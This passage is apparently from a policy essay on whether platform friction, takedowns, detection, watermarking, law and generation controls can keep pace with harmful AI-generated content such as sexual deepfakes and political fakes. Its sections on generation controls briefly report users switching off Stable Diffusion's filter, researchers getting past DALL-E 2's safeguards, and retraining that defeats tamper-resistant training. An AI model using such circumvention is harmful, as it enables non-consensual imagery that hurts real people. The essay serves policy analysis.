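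Guriev and colleagues also estimated that the prompts worked by making people think more about their reputation and by making sharing more of a nuisance. Changes in people's beliefs about a tweet's accuracy contributed almost nothing, even when the prompt offered a fact-check. This fits the social-cost explanation and suggests that prompts would have little effect on someone posting from a throwaway account with no reputation to lose.

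### Labels on AI-made items

An AI label shows how an item was made, not whether it is false. A campaign's AI-generated cartoon may mislead nobody, and a real photograph with a false caption would get no label. The tests at TikTok and Facebook used warnings about doubtful or sensitive claims, so they are poor evidence about AI labels. If Guriev and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an AI label would reduce sharing mainly where people find it embarrassing to share synthetic material, which may be true of a news bulletin but is much less likely for a joke.

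Even labels that address accuracy have a mixed record. The Prosocial Design Network describes a large study on Facebook Messenger in the Global South in which accuracy reminders reduced people's intention to share misinformation but fact-check labels didn't. Labelling only some false stories can also make the unlabelled ones look more accurate. This is a particular worry for AI labels, because a study of social platforms reported by DIGIT found visible labels on only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation.

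### Prompts that teach

A prompt would be much more useful if people learned from it and shared more carefully afterwards. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) explored this in a simulated network in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*. Each user has a feed of limited length and either posts something new or reshares something from the feed, usually the most engaging post. A low-quality post is as likely to be engaging as a high-quality one.

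The researchers then added two parameters. The first, f (unrelated to the f for harm), is the probability that a prompt stops a user from resharing. The second, ℓ, is the probability that a user who has seen a prompt before has learned from it and chooses what to reshare by quality instead of engagement.

When nobody learned, prompts reduced the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged, much as Twitter's retweet button reduced sharing of reliable and unreliable outlets alike. When prompts stopped 10% of reshares and everyone who saw one learned from it, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47. When the chance of learning was one half, it reached about 0.41. More frequent prompts didn't improve quality further because they also blocked people who had already learned to choose well. Even under the best settings, the correlation between a post's quality and its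 popularity was only 0.139.

The simulation assumes that people learn from prompts, but the evidence for that is thin. The most encouraging result comes from Twitter's offensive-reply trial, in which 4.3% fewer users in the prompted group than in the control group went on to write a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The Facebook reminders had no detectable effect over three weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested a far more intensive lesson, conversations with an AI, and found that they reduced belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at spotting them.

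In *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), Jahn and colleagues suggest short quizzes on a platform's rules and outline a field experiment to test them. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen described that experiment as the next step. In *The case against efficiency* (2026), Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue for more friction on social media and propose several experiments.

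### How much growth prompts can offset

The field results are below, again on the assumption that exposure falls by the same percentage as whatever the researchers measured.

| Prompt | Who ran the test | Measured reduction | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy adverts on Facebook, first hour, recent sharers of misinformation | Meta | 2.6% fewer people sharing misinformation | 1.03 |
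| The same adverts over three weeks | Meta | None detectable | About 1 |
| Accuracy adverts on Twitter, recent sharers | Academics | 3.7% less low-quality content shared | 1.04 |
| Interruption on COVID-19 links | Facebook | 5.25% fewer views of confirmed misinformation | 1.06 |
| Offensive-reply prompt | Twitter | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | 1.07 |
| Invitation to comment before retweeting | Academics, without randomisation | Over 15% fewer retweets of news | 1.2 |
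| Warning on unverified videos | TikTok | 24% lower share rate | 1.3, for flagged videos only |

The Twitter advert trial probably provides the best estimate for false news, because outside researchers ran it, assigned users at random and tracked real sharing for more than a week. Its break-even volume is 1.04, so a 4% rise in the number of harmful items would cancel the gain. For users who saw the adverts, the break-even volume is still only 1.07. The 10% and 20% cuts that Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated look optimistic for reminders of this kind.

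Lin and colleagues argue that small effects can grow, because preventing one share also prevents the later shares that would have followed from it. In the sharing model, if everyone who saw an item became 3.7% less likely to reshare it, an R of 0.8 would fall to 0.77, and the break-even volume would be 1.15. The break-even volume would be 1.7 for an item with an R of 0.95, but only 1.01 for one with an R of 0.23, the value suggested by the average Twitter cascade. Reminders could therefore do some good against the few falsehoods that spread mainly from person to person, provided the platform showed the reminders to almost everybody several times a day.

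Prompts to pause do not change the audience a post has before anyone shares it, which includes the source's followers. *Follow Nudges without Budges*, a 2025 field experiment, tested nudges on people who followed sources of misinformation and found no change in whom they followed.

### People who mean to share, and accounts that can't reflect

All these prompts work on people who would rather not have shared the item, or who at least don't want others to see them sharing it. Many people have no such qualms. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that people willingly spread claims they know are false when they expect social rewards or find the claims entertaining. Extreme partisans may do it to help their own side or hurt the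 other. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly notes that people may judge entertainment news by how entertaining it is as well as by whether it is true.

The line between careless and deliberate sharing isn't perfectly sharp. In the offensive-reply trial, people who wrote five or more such replies cancelled their first one 11% of the time, the same rate as people who wrote only one. A prompt might make a teenager reconsider posting a fake nude of a classmate, if the app could recognise the picture. But it is very unlikely to stop a blackmailer, who has already thought about what they are doing.

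Prompts reduce harmful sharing by a smaller percentage as automated posting grows, because a script can select "share anyway". Suppose careless people account for 80% of harmful sharing, and a prompt cuts their sharing by 10%. The total falls by 8%. If an operator then adds automated accounts that double the amount of harmful sharing, careless people account for only 40% of it, and the same prompt cuts the total by 4%. Prompts can still reduce sharing by people who pass on the operator's fakes.

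Requiring effort or payment might slow those accounts even though a request to reflect can't. Jahn and colleagues mention puzzles, quizzes and tiny payments as possible forms of friction. Current models could easily pass a multiple-choice quiz on a platform's rules. A ten-second delay before each post would still let one account post 8,640 times a day, and an operator with a thousand accounts could run them all at once.

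Payments are more promising, because automation doesn't make them cheaper. A fee would set a minimum for d, the cost of distributing an item. At one cent per post, someone who shares ten posts a day would pay about $3 a month, while an operator who makes a million posts would pay $10,000. That might deter a hobbyist or a small-time scammer, but a state-backed campaign could easily afford it.

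## Can platforms find and remove harmful AI output in time?

Removal works against blackmailers and automated accounts as well as careless people, because a script that can click past a friction prompt still can't share a deleted post. Removal doesn't help people who have already seen the post, so its value depends heavily on the *takedown delay*, the time between posting and removal.

### How long illegal posts stay up

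Some of the best public data come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 records in which a platform said it acted because content was illegal. Each record gives the dates of the post and the decision. The study excludes X because its data contained suspicious patterns.

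They then fitted a curve to each platform's delays. If τ is the expected delay in days, the fraction of these items still online t days after posting is about

e^(−t/τ).

The last column below applies this formula to the first week.

| Platform | Records | Expected delay | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
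| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright cases, which make up 92% of its records. YouTube's expected delay was 12 days for hate speech and 88 days for material that endangers children. On TikTok, the expected delay was five days for child sexual abuse material, six for non-consensual intimate imagery and 54 for fraud. The audit doesn't separate AI-made items from the rest.

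These delays could overstate or understate how long platforms take to remove harmful content in general. The audit excludes decisions that platforms attributed to a breach of their own terms rather than to illegality, which make up more than 99% of the database. If platforms automatically delete the most obvious material under their own terms, the audit over-represents slow and disputed cases. But it also covers only items that a platform eventually found, and the fitted curves understate the longest delays.

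### What a delay costs in views

To estimate how many views these delays allow, Truong and colleagues adapted the simulated network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts from the earlier work on flooding. Users post new messages or reshare ones from their feeds, and 1% of new messages are illegal. At every step, the simulated platform removes each illegal message from all feeds with a fixed probability, which the researchers set to match a chosen τ. They ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

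| Expected delay | Reduction in illegal content | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Under nine hours | About 95% to 100% on every measure | 20 or more |
| One day | About 60% in views and reach | 2.5 |
| More than 46 days | Negligible | About 1 |

All five platforms had expected delays longer than a day. On Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, the delays were so long that removal made no significant difference to how much illegal content was in people's feeds.

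The nine-hour figure probably overstates the benefit of fast removal. The model removes an item with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ) at each step, where τ is the delay in days, so one step represents a day. About 93% of illegal items are removed in the first step with a nine-hour delay, and about 63% with a one-day delay. These percentages are close to the reductions in the table, which suggests that the simulation mostly reflects how many items the platform catches in the first step. It can't show how many views an item collects in its first few hours. In the simulated removal of election rumours on Twitter, a delay of only four hours let 44% of the posts through.

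In the model, illegal messages are also as appealing as legal ones. If real illegal posts are more engaging than other posts, delays do more harm than the model suggests. People rarely reshare CSAM, so delays may do less harm there. Simulated users see only what the accounts they follow have shared, so the model leaves out recommended posts from strangers' accounts. Such recommendations can quickly give a video a large audience.

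### What happens when the supply grows

Truong and colleagues also varied the share of new messages that were illegal, from 0.03% to 0.9%, and found no significant change in the percentage by which removal reduced illegal content. With an expected delay of about three days, the amount left in feeds scaled with the amount without removal to the power of 0.94. So if the supply of illegal content rises enough to put ten times as much in unmoderated feeds as before, moderated feeds will contain about 8.7 times as much as before.

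If the supply of harmful content grows and a platform still removes each item just as quickly, removal prevents the same percentage of views, but people see more harmful content overall. Suppose 1,000 illegal items would each get 1,000 views if nobody removed them, and removal after a day on average cuts the total from one million views to 400,000. If the supply grows tenfold and the platform works just as fast, the total rises to about four million views.

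The simulation makes the strong assumption that the platform works just as fast with ten times as many items, because it doesn't include staff who can fall behind. If the extra items meant that reviewers took seven weeks instead of a day, removal would do almost nothing and exposure would approach ten million.

More reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because most of the delay seems to occur before anyone at the platform knows about the item. In 2024, most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice. In Germany and Austria in 2022, platforms removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of a notice. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay in their audit came before detection, though they can't measure this directly because the database doesn't record when a platform first learned of an item. The fake Connolly bulletin seems to have been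 an exception, if the Electoral Commission did notice it within minutes.

### Recognising a copy

Platforms can find harmful images most reliably when those images are already known. A platform can compute a short fingerprint, or *perceptual hash*, for every uploaded picture and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known harmful pictures. Unlike an ordinary checksum, which changes completely if somebody alters one pixel, a perceptual hash changes only slightly when somebody crops a picture or adds a little text, so the platform can still recognise it. Facebook's version, PDQ, reduces each image to 256 bits.

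PhotoDNA, a widely used tool for finding CSAM, works this way. As Rescorla explains, such tools check only whether a picture resembles one already in the database, not whether it shows abuse. A newly generated picture doesn't resemble any of them, so somebody has to find it by other means before matching can detect further copies.

This means matching copes with growth much less well than the usual break-even formula implies. Suppose people post 1,000 harmful pictures, of which 900 are copies of known ones. Perfect matching removes those 900 and leaves 100, a 90% cut that would normally offset a tenfold rise in volume. But if generators add 900 new pictures, matching catches none of them, and 1,000 harmful pictures are again online, although the total posted has risen only 1.9-fold. Someone harassing a particular person could also generate a new picture after each removal, so the victim would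 have to seek removal again each time.

### Recognising something new

To find an item nobody has seen before, a platform needs a *classifier*, a program that estimates from an item's content whether it belongs to a forbidden category. How well a classifier can work depends on the category.

Nudity is fairly easy to detect, and companies already have tools for it. But a classifier is no better than a generator at telling whether the person in a picture consented. Rescorla thinks it may be feasible to recognise sexual images of younger children, but very difficult to tell people just under 18 from people just over it. A platform that allows adult pornography has to judge both consent and age, which it could avoid by banning all nudity.

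For these categories, it often doesn't matter whether AI made an image, since a picture of abuse is illegal either way. Companies had marked as AI-generated only a small fraction of the files that NCMEC's staff classed that way. They may not have checked, so this doesn't show how well their software can detect such files.

For political fakes, it matters more whether an item is synthetic, because the only forbidden thing about a fake bulletin is its pretence of being real. Detector errors are therefore a serious problem, and Rescorla judges that the best detectors have extremely high error rates. Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine videos. It flags 950 fakes and 4,950 genuine videos, so a platform that deleted everything flagged would mostly delete real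 footage. Having people check each flagged video first would add delay. If the share of fakes rose to 10%, they would have 14,000 flagged videos to check instead of 5,900.

Detectors are also easier to beat when fakes are easy to generate. If each version of a fake has a 5% chance of passing, independent of the others, an attacker who can test versions privately needs about 20 attempts on average to get one through. That much work might have deterred someone editing each version by hand, but a video model can generate the versions with little human effort. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes posted by careless users might therefore catch very few of those posted by a determined attacker.

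### Marks that travel with the file

If generators marked everything they made, platforms wouldn't have to guess which content was AI-generated. Google's image generator Nano Banana, for example, adds an invisible watermark called SynthID, and anyone can ask Google whether a picture contains it. But people have built tools that remove SynthID. Rescorla also cites theoretical work suggesting that an unremovable watermark may be impossible, especially if outsiders know how it works and how to detect it. Platforms can use watermarks to find output from people who don't mind it being found or haven't bothered to remove the mark. Open-weight models can produce images without a mark.

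Signed records of where a file came from, such as those under the C2PA standard, are instead vulnerable to forgery. A forger might gain a lot by adding a valid signature to a fake, though nothing by stripping one from a real photograph. Each camera has to hold its own secret key to sign pictures. Rescorla expects dedicated attackers to extract keys from at least some devices, which would let them sign synthetic images as genuine and cast doubt on the whole system.

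Viewers also have to see the record. LinkedIn and some other platforms check and display C2PA information, but no web browser does. A platform can't delete footage just because it lacks a signature, since most genuine footage is unsigned and would be deleted too.

Publishers such as RTÉ could add signatures themselves, which would avoid most of the problems with cameras and editing software. But most platforms don't seriously try to verify their users' identities, and few people have a digital identity document that a website would accept.

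A company that runs both the generator and the platform can find harmful output much more easily. When Grok made images undressing women on X, the chatbot's own account posted them, and researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images within days, according to CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*. X could have found them all by looking through that account's posts, without any watermark or classifier.

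### Chats that the platform can't read

WhatsApp's encryption prevents its servers from comparing pictures with a list, but the app on each user's phone could do it. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed a system that would work as follows:

1. WhatsApp collects fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be false and sends the list to every phone.
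2. When a user is about to send an image, the app computes its fingerprint and looks for a match.
3. If it finds one, it attaches a warning or refuses to send the image.
4. Otherwise it encrypts the message and sends it as usual.
5. The recipient's phone decrypts the image and checks it again, in case the list has changed or the sender has evaded the first check.

The researchers estimated the potential benefit using data from public political groups around the 2018 Brazilian and 2019 Indian elections. They found 135 false images in the Brazilian groups and 205 in the Indian ones, then counted how often people shared them before and after a fact-checker debunked them. The share that came after debunking was 40.7% in Brazil and 82.2% in India, or 71.7% in India without one image that people shared more than a thousand times.

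If the app had blocked every later share, and exposure had fallen in proportion, the break-even volume would have been about 1.7 in Brazil and 5.6 in India, or 3.5 without the outlier. These figures cover only images that fact-checkers had already debunked, so the break-even volume for all false images would be lower. Fact-checkers choose popular falsehoods, many of which at the time were old pictures with new captions, and matching works very well on those. A generator could make a different picture for every group, and none of these would be on the list of debunked images.

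Such a system also changes what encryption guarantees. WhatsApp still could not read messages in transit, but the app would check them before encrypting them, and Reis and colleagues acknowledge that the extra software creates more opportunities for security breaches. They suggest that Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, could keep statistics on how often matches occur and which users repeatedly send flagged images. Some people would reasonably see that as surveillance, and a government could demand that the list include images it merely dislikes.

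### Notes instead of removal

Community Notes on X leave a post up and add context below it. A note becomes visible to everyone only after contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. This guards against partisan notes, but the post keeps spreading while contributors write and rate a note.

Suppose a note halves a post's later views. If it appears when the post already has 80% of the views it would otherwise get, it prevents only 10% of them, which gives a break-even volume of 1.1. If it appears after 20%, it prevents 40%, for a break-even volume of about 1.7. Unlike deletion, a note also tells later viewers what is wrong with the post, but people who saw the post earlier may never see the note. Notes also depend on volunteers' time, which doesn't increase when AI models produce more falsehoods.

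In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use notes of this kind instead. It also said that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal material and serious violations, and that for lesser violations it would wait for somebody to report a post. Meta would therefore stop searching for lesser violations itself, even though most of the delay seems to occur before detection.

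### Forty-eight hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on reports from victims. Since May 19, 2026, it has required platforms to give people a way to request removal of intimate images shared without their consent, and to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the National Law Review, a request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the image wasn't consensual, and contact details. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

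The 48-hour deadline runs from the victim's complaint, so the Act doesn't limit how long an image can circulate before then. If a student discovers a fake nude after five days and the platform uses the full 48 hours, the picture is up for a week, by which time the whole school may have seen it. If the image is shared in a private group that excludes the victim, she may never find out about it and so never complain. The duty to find copies also covers only identical ones, and a generator can easily make variations. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) adds that it is unclear what "reasonable efforts" means.

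Still, legal pressure can make platforms act faster. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X took down AI-generated nude images far more quickly when the complaint cited copyright law than when it cited X's own nudity policy. X was evidently able to remove the images quickly but didn't do so under its own policy. The Act gives legal leverage to people who don't own the copyright in a picture of themselves, backed by a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

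The FTC enforces these duties. It wrote to at least 15 large technology companies before the deadline and opened a complaints website on the day the rules took effect (FTC, 2026). The next day it warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The FTC said the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. A company could presumably fix the problem by adding a request form and go on selling the tool.

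In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates predicted that companies would not comply properly until somebody took them to court. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had ignored them. Neither source shows how many platforms meet the deadline, or whether fewer people now see these images.

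Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals and small sites. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from a group that campaigned for the Act, reports the first conviction under the Act's criminal provisions, in April 2026. The man had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He also harassed his victims by phone call, voicemail and text message, so removing every picture from a platform within an hour would not have stopped all of the harassment.

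Fast removal also threatens lawful speech. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. Techdirt (2026) objects that the law gives the person whose post is removed no right to appeal and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. The result is what Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford calls a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic, in which a platform risks very little by deleting everything people complain about but risks a fine if it stops to check.

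Europe has moved away from fixed deadlines, partly because of this problem. Germany and Austria used to give platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in 2020 because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's decision. The DSA, which replaced such rules, requires only that platforms act "expeditiously". Truong and colleagues suggest deleting obvious cases immediately and demoting doubtful ones until someone reviews them. That seems sensible because platforms can reverse a mistaken demotion, but they still have to find the post first.

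### Sites that don't want to remove anything

Some sites exist to host harmful material, whereas the discussion so far assumes a platform that would prefer not to. MrDeepfakes was one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes until it closed on May 5, 2025, saying that a critical service provider had stopped serving it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

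Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B. For each site, they combined sections for other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the two events. They used this average to estimate what the deepfake section would have looked like without the events.

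| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Larger change than in every comparison section? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and other fakes | 737 more | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 more | Yes |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked someone to make a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The researchers found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites.

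They conclude that the events moved activity around instead of reducing it. The events clearly didn't stop the growth of deepfakes on these sites, but it is less clear that the events caused that growth. On Website A, the rise began in March, before either event, around the time of a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days in April. AI tools may have helped deepfakes grow faster than other pornography, which the comparison sections wouldn't capture.

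Former MrDeepfakes users also probably can't account for all of the growth. An earlier study counted about 49,000 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 130 a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than 700 a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier near the end, and posts on different sites aren't equivalent, but the difference is large. A growing supply of images would explain it better than migration.

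The study ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so it doesn't measure the effect of enforcement. Since then, the US government has seized two domains that published deepfake nudes, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, according to NCOSE. Ofcom, the British regulator, has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and Website B.

Rescorla thinks the most practical approach is to concentrate on mainstream platforms, including those that run AI models, because they have their own reasons to keep this material out. Apple and Google already ban pornographic apps from their stores, so people mostly watch pornography on the web. Excluding deepfakes from mainstream platforms in the same way could make them harder to produce and share, and keep them away from people who aren't looking for them. This would help with a fake meant for a wide public, but much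 less when someone requests a fake picture of a female colleague on 4chan and then sends it round the office.

If the platforms willing to remove harmful AI output account for 80% of exposure to it, instant and perfect removal on all of them would cut exposure by 80%, and a fivefold rise in volume would cancel that reduction. A smaller rise would be enough if people moved to sites that remove nothing. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

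## Do controls on generation work better?

Some sites refuse to remove anything, which limits what distribution controls can do about sexual deepfakes. Generation controls don't need those sites to cooperate because they work by stopping the images from being made.

Generation controls also reduce the harm that occurs without an audience. In the earlier notation, the total harm from N items is N(f + kx). Distribution controls lower only x, while generation controls lower N, which reduces both terms. If half the harm occurs without an audience, preventing half the items does as much good as preventing every view.

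The break-even test works the same way as before. If a control cuts the number of harmful items by a share g, attempts to make them can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − g) before the gain disappears. But people may turn to another tool. If they remake a share m of the blocked items elsewhere, the break-even volume is

1/(1 − g(1 − m)).

| Share of items the control blocks | Break-even if people remake none | If they remake half | If they remake 90% |
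|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If people remake half of what a control blocks, improving the control from 90% to 99% hardly helps. Most of the evidence on generation controls is about how much they block (g), and very little is about how much of the blocked material people remake (m).

### Filtering Stable Diffusion's training data

The best-known success comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The company released the first versions between August and October 2022, after training them on web data that contained a lot of pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered adult content out of the training data. Many users disliked the result, and the company appears to have gone back to training on explicit material for SDXL, released in July 2023.

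Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images made with each generation, and for altered models tagged as explicit.

| | Versions 1.x | Versions 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit material in the training data | Yes | Filtered | Apparently yes |
| Search hits for explicit images | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Altered models tagged explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit altered models per non-explicit one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

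The hits are totals for three search terms, so they may count some images more than once. They are also minimums for 1.x and SDXL, because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search.

The bottom row of the table suggests a much smaller effect than the drop from 179,000 hits to 128, which would give a break-even volume of about 1,400, far above anything platforms have achieved. The ratios in that row imply that users made about 76,000 non-explicit altered models from 1.x and only about 900 from 2.x, so people largely ignored 2.x for every purpose. Non-explicit altered models fell about 80-fold and explicit ones about 200-fold, so the fall specific to explicit models was only about 2.5-fold.

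The fairer figure depends on why people ignored 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said the community abandoned it because it couldn't make explicit images. If that is right, the filter accounts for much more than a 2.5-fold fall. But another user complained that 2.x was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and the researchers list changes to the model's architecture and in the community's preferences as other possible causes. Their counts also cover all explicit images, not just NCII.

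A bigger problem is that these figures describe only what people did with each model. Anyone disappointed by 2.x could go back to 1.x and could later move to SDXL, so m was probably high. The comparison is good evidence that filtering made a model much less useful for explicit images, but it doesn't show that people made fewer explicit images overall.

The filter also lasted for only one generation of the model. Stability AI seems to have dropped it within eight months, after a backlash from users. Facebook's emergency measures ended similarly. Controls on generation, like controls on distribution, therefore depend on a company's willingness to keep them.

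OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed model four months before Stable Diffusion came out. Researchers got some explicit images past its safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of particular people at scale. Stability AI supplied a filter for explicit images with the first release of Stable Diffusion, but users who downloaded the model could turn it off.

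### A few video models

Open-weight video models reached a similar stage in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month, on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. Two families accounted for 86% of the results in explicit Reddit forums, compared with about 40% in general ones. On Civitai, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the explicit videos, but this mostly reflects its general popularity, since it also accounted for 91% of the other videos.

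This concentration gives a few developers unusual influence. If explicit videos came evenly from hundreds of models, restraint by any one developer would make almost no difference.

Alibaba did report, in one sentence of its technical report, that it scored all the training data for inappropriate content and filtered it. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's popularity that this wasn't a strong safeguard, and Alibaba didn't reply to their questions. The filter may have been too weak from the start. Altered models account for much of the misuse, however, so the filter may instead have worked until users retrained the model on explicit material. The published information isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two have different implications for other developers.

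Most of the other developers reported even less. None of the ten described defences added after training, a staged release, or tests of what the model could do after someone retrained it on explicit material. Some may have taken precautions without reporting them, but the record of open-weight video models is mostly evidence of what happens when developers barely try generation controls, and only weak evidence that such controls fail.

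### How long built-in controls last

A user can try to teach a model what its developer filtered out of the training data. Researchers measure a model's resistance to this in retraining steps, each one small adjustment to the weights.

The most encouraging results concern biological threats. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering training data greatly reduced text models' knowledge of these threats, and the models then resisted thousands of steps of retraining. In one case, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents.

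A filter aimed at narrow scientific topics had no lasting effect. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others don't. It is also unclear whether filtering can help prevent hacking, because attacking a system takes much of the same knowledge as defending it.

Users can get around even a successful filter by giving the model a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answers, but somebody has to find the right text first. Human experts are better at this than novices. Models that know more about a subject may also be better at it, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. If they are, a model without that knowledge would be less help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

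In tamper-resistant training, the developer adjusts a finished model to make it harder to retrain for harmful uses. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Outside testers have been much more successful at breaking them, and the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

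The same caution applies to image generators. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones, but that figure comes from the method's inventors.

Casper and colleagues note that retraining a model for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so resistance to that much retraining is less impressive than it sounds. Skill and suitable training material may be larger obstacles than money, though nobody knows how much larger. Only one person has to overcome these obstacles, because once they upload the retrained model, everyone else can download it. The value of tamper resistance therefore depends partly on what hosting sites allow.

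### Removing models from hosting sites

In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that the technology news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual sexual images.

Users then organised to save the banned models, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Hosting sites therefore have takedown delays too, and these may do more harm than a platform's delay in removing a picture. The platform can still delete the picture and its copies, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep making new pictures with it indefinitely.

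It is hard to tell what share of the banned models the 5,000 represent. Users trained about 446,000 small add-on models on Civitai in 2024, by the site's own count, but most may not have depicted real people. A re-uploaded model may also attract fewer users than it did on a site where people could easily browse for it. The number of images people made with these models before and after the ban would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have collected those figures.

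The study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro offers one indirect test, because it covers the months after Civitai's ban, up to September 2025. Over that period, posts in the main deepfake sections of the three sites they studied rose compared with the researchers' estimates. If the ban greatly reduced the number of new images, it didn't lead to a fall in posts on these sites, but posts might have risen even faster without it.

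Ding and colleagues describe the usual result of such removals as whack-a-mole, with another model or app soon replacing the one that disappeared. Their map of the technologies involved suggests that this happens because a ban on one hosting site leaves the training data, other hosts, apps, search engines and payment systems in place. But the map also shows which companies have influence over many sites at once. Payment processors helped push Civitai into its ban, and MrDeepfakes closed after losing a service provider.

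### Grok, where one owner controlled both

Grok is the most informative case because xAI made the chatbot and owned X, where the images appeared. xAI could therefore restrict generation, distribution or both.

In December 2025 Grok gained a feature that let people on X edit a photograph by replying to it with a request. Use of the feature rose sharply on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, put the figure at about three million, using a broader definition that also covered men and children.

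Estimates of the peak rate are less consistent. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Kamachee and colleagues give a peak of 7,751 an hour, also from Oh's counts. Yet Conger and colleagues' total averages more than 8,000 an hour over all nine days. The counts must use different methods or definitions, so 7,751 is best read as a rough figure for the busiest period.

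X then restricted generation in two steps. On January 8 or 9, depending on the source, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues say that the first step significantly reduced the number of images, but don't give a figure. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, measured the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing. That share fell from about half in the last week of December to below 10% on January 13 and 14. If the total number of images had stayed the same, this fivefold drop would give a break-even volume of about 5.

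The total number of images also fell. Subscribers had generated 22% of the images before the first restriction and generated virtually all of them afterwards. If they continued at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. Together with the fivefold drop in the share, this would mean about 96% fewer images of people in minimal clothing, for a break-even volume of about 23.

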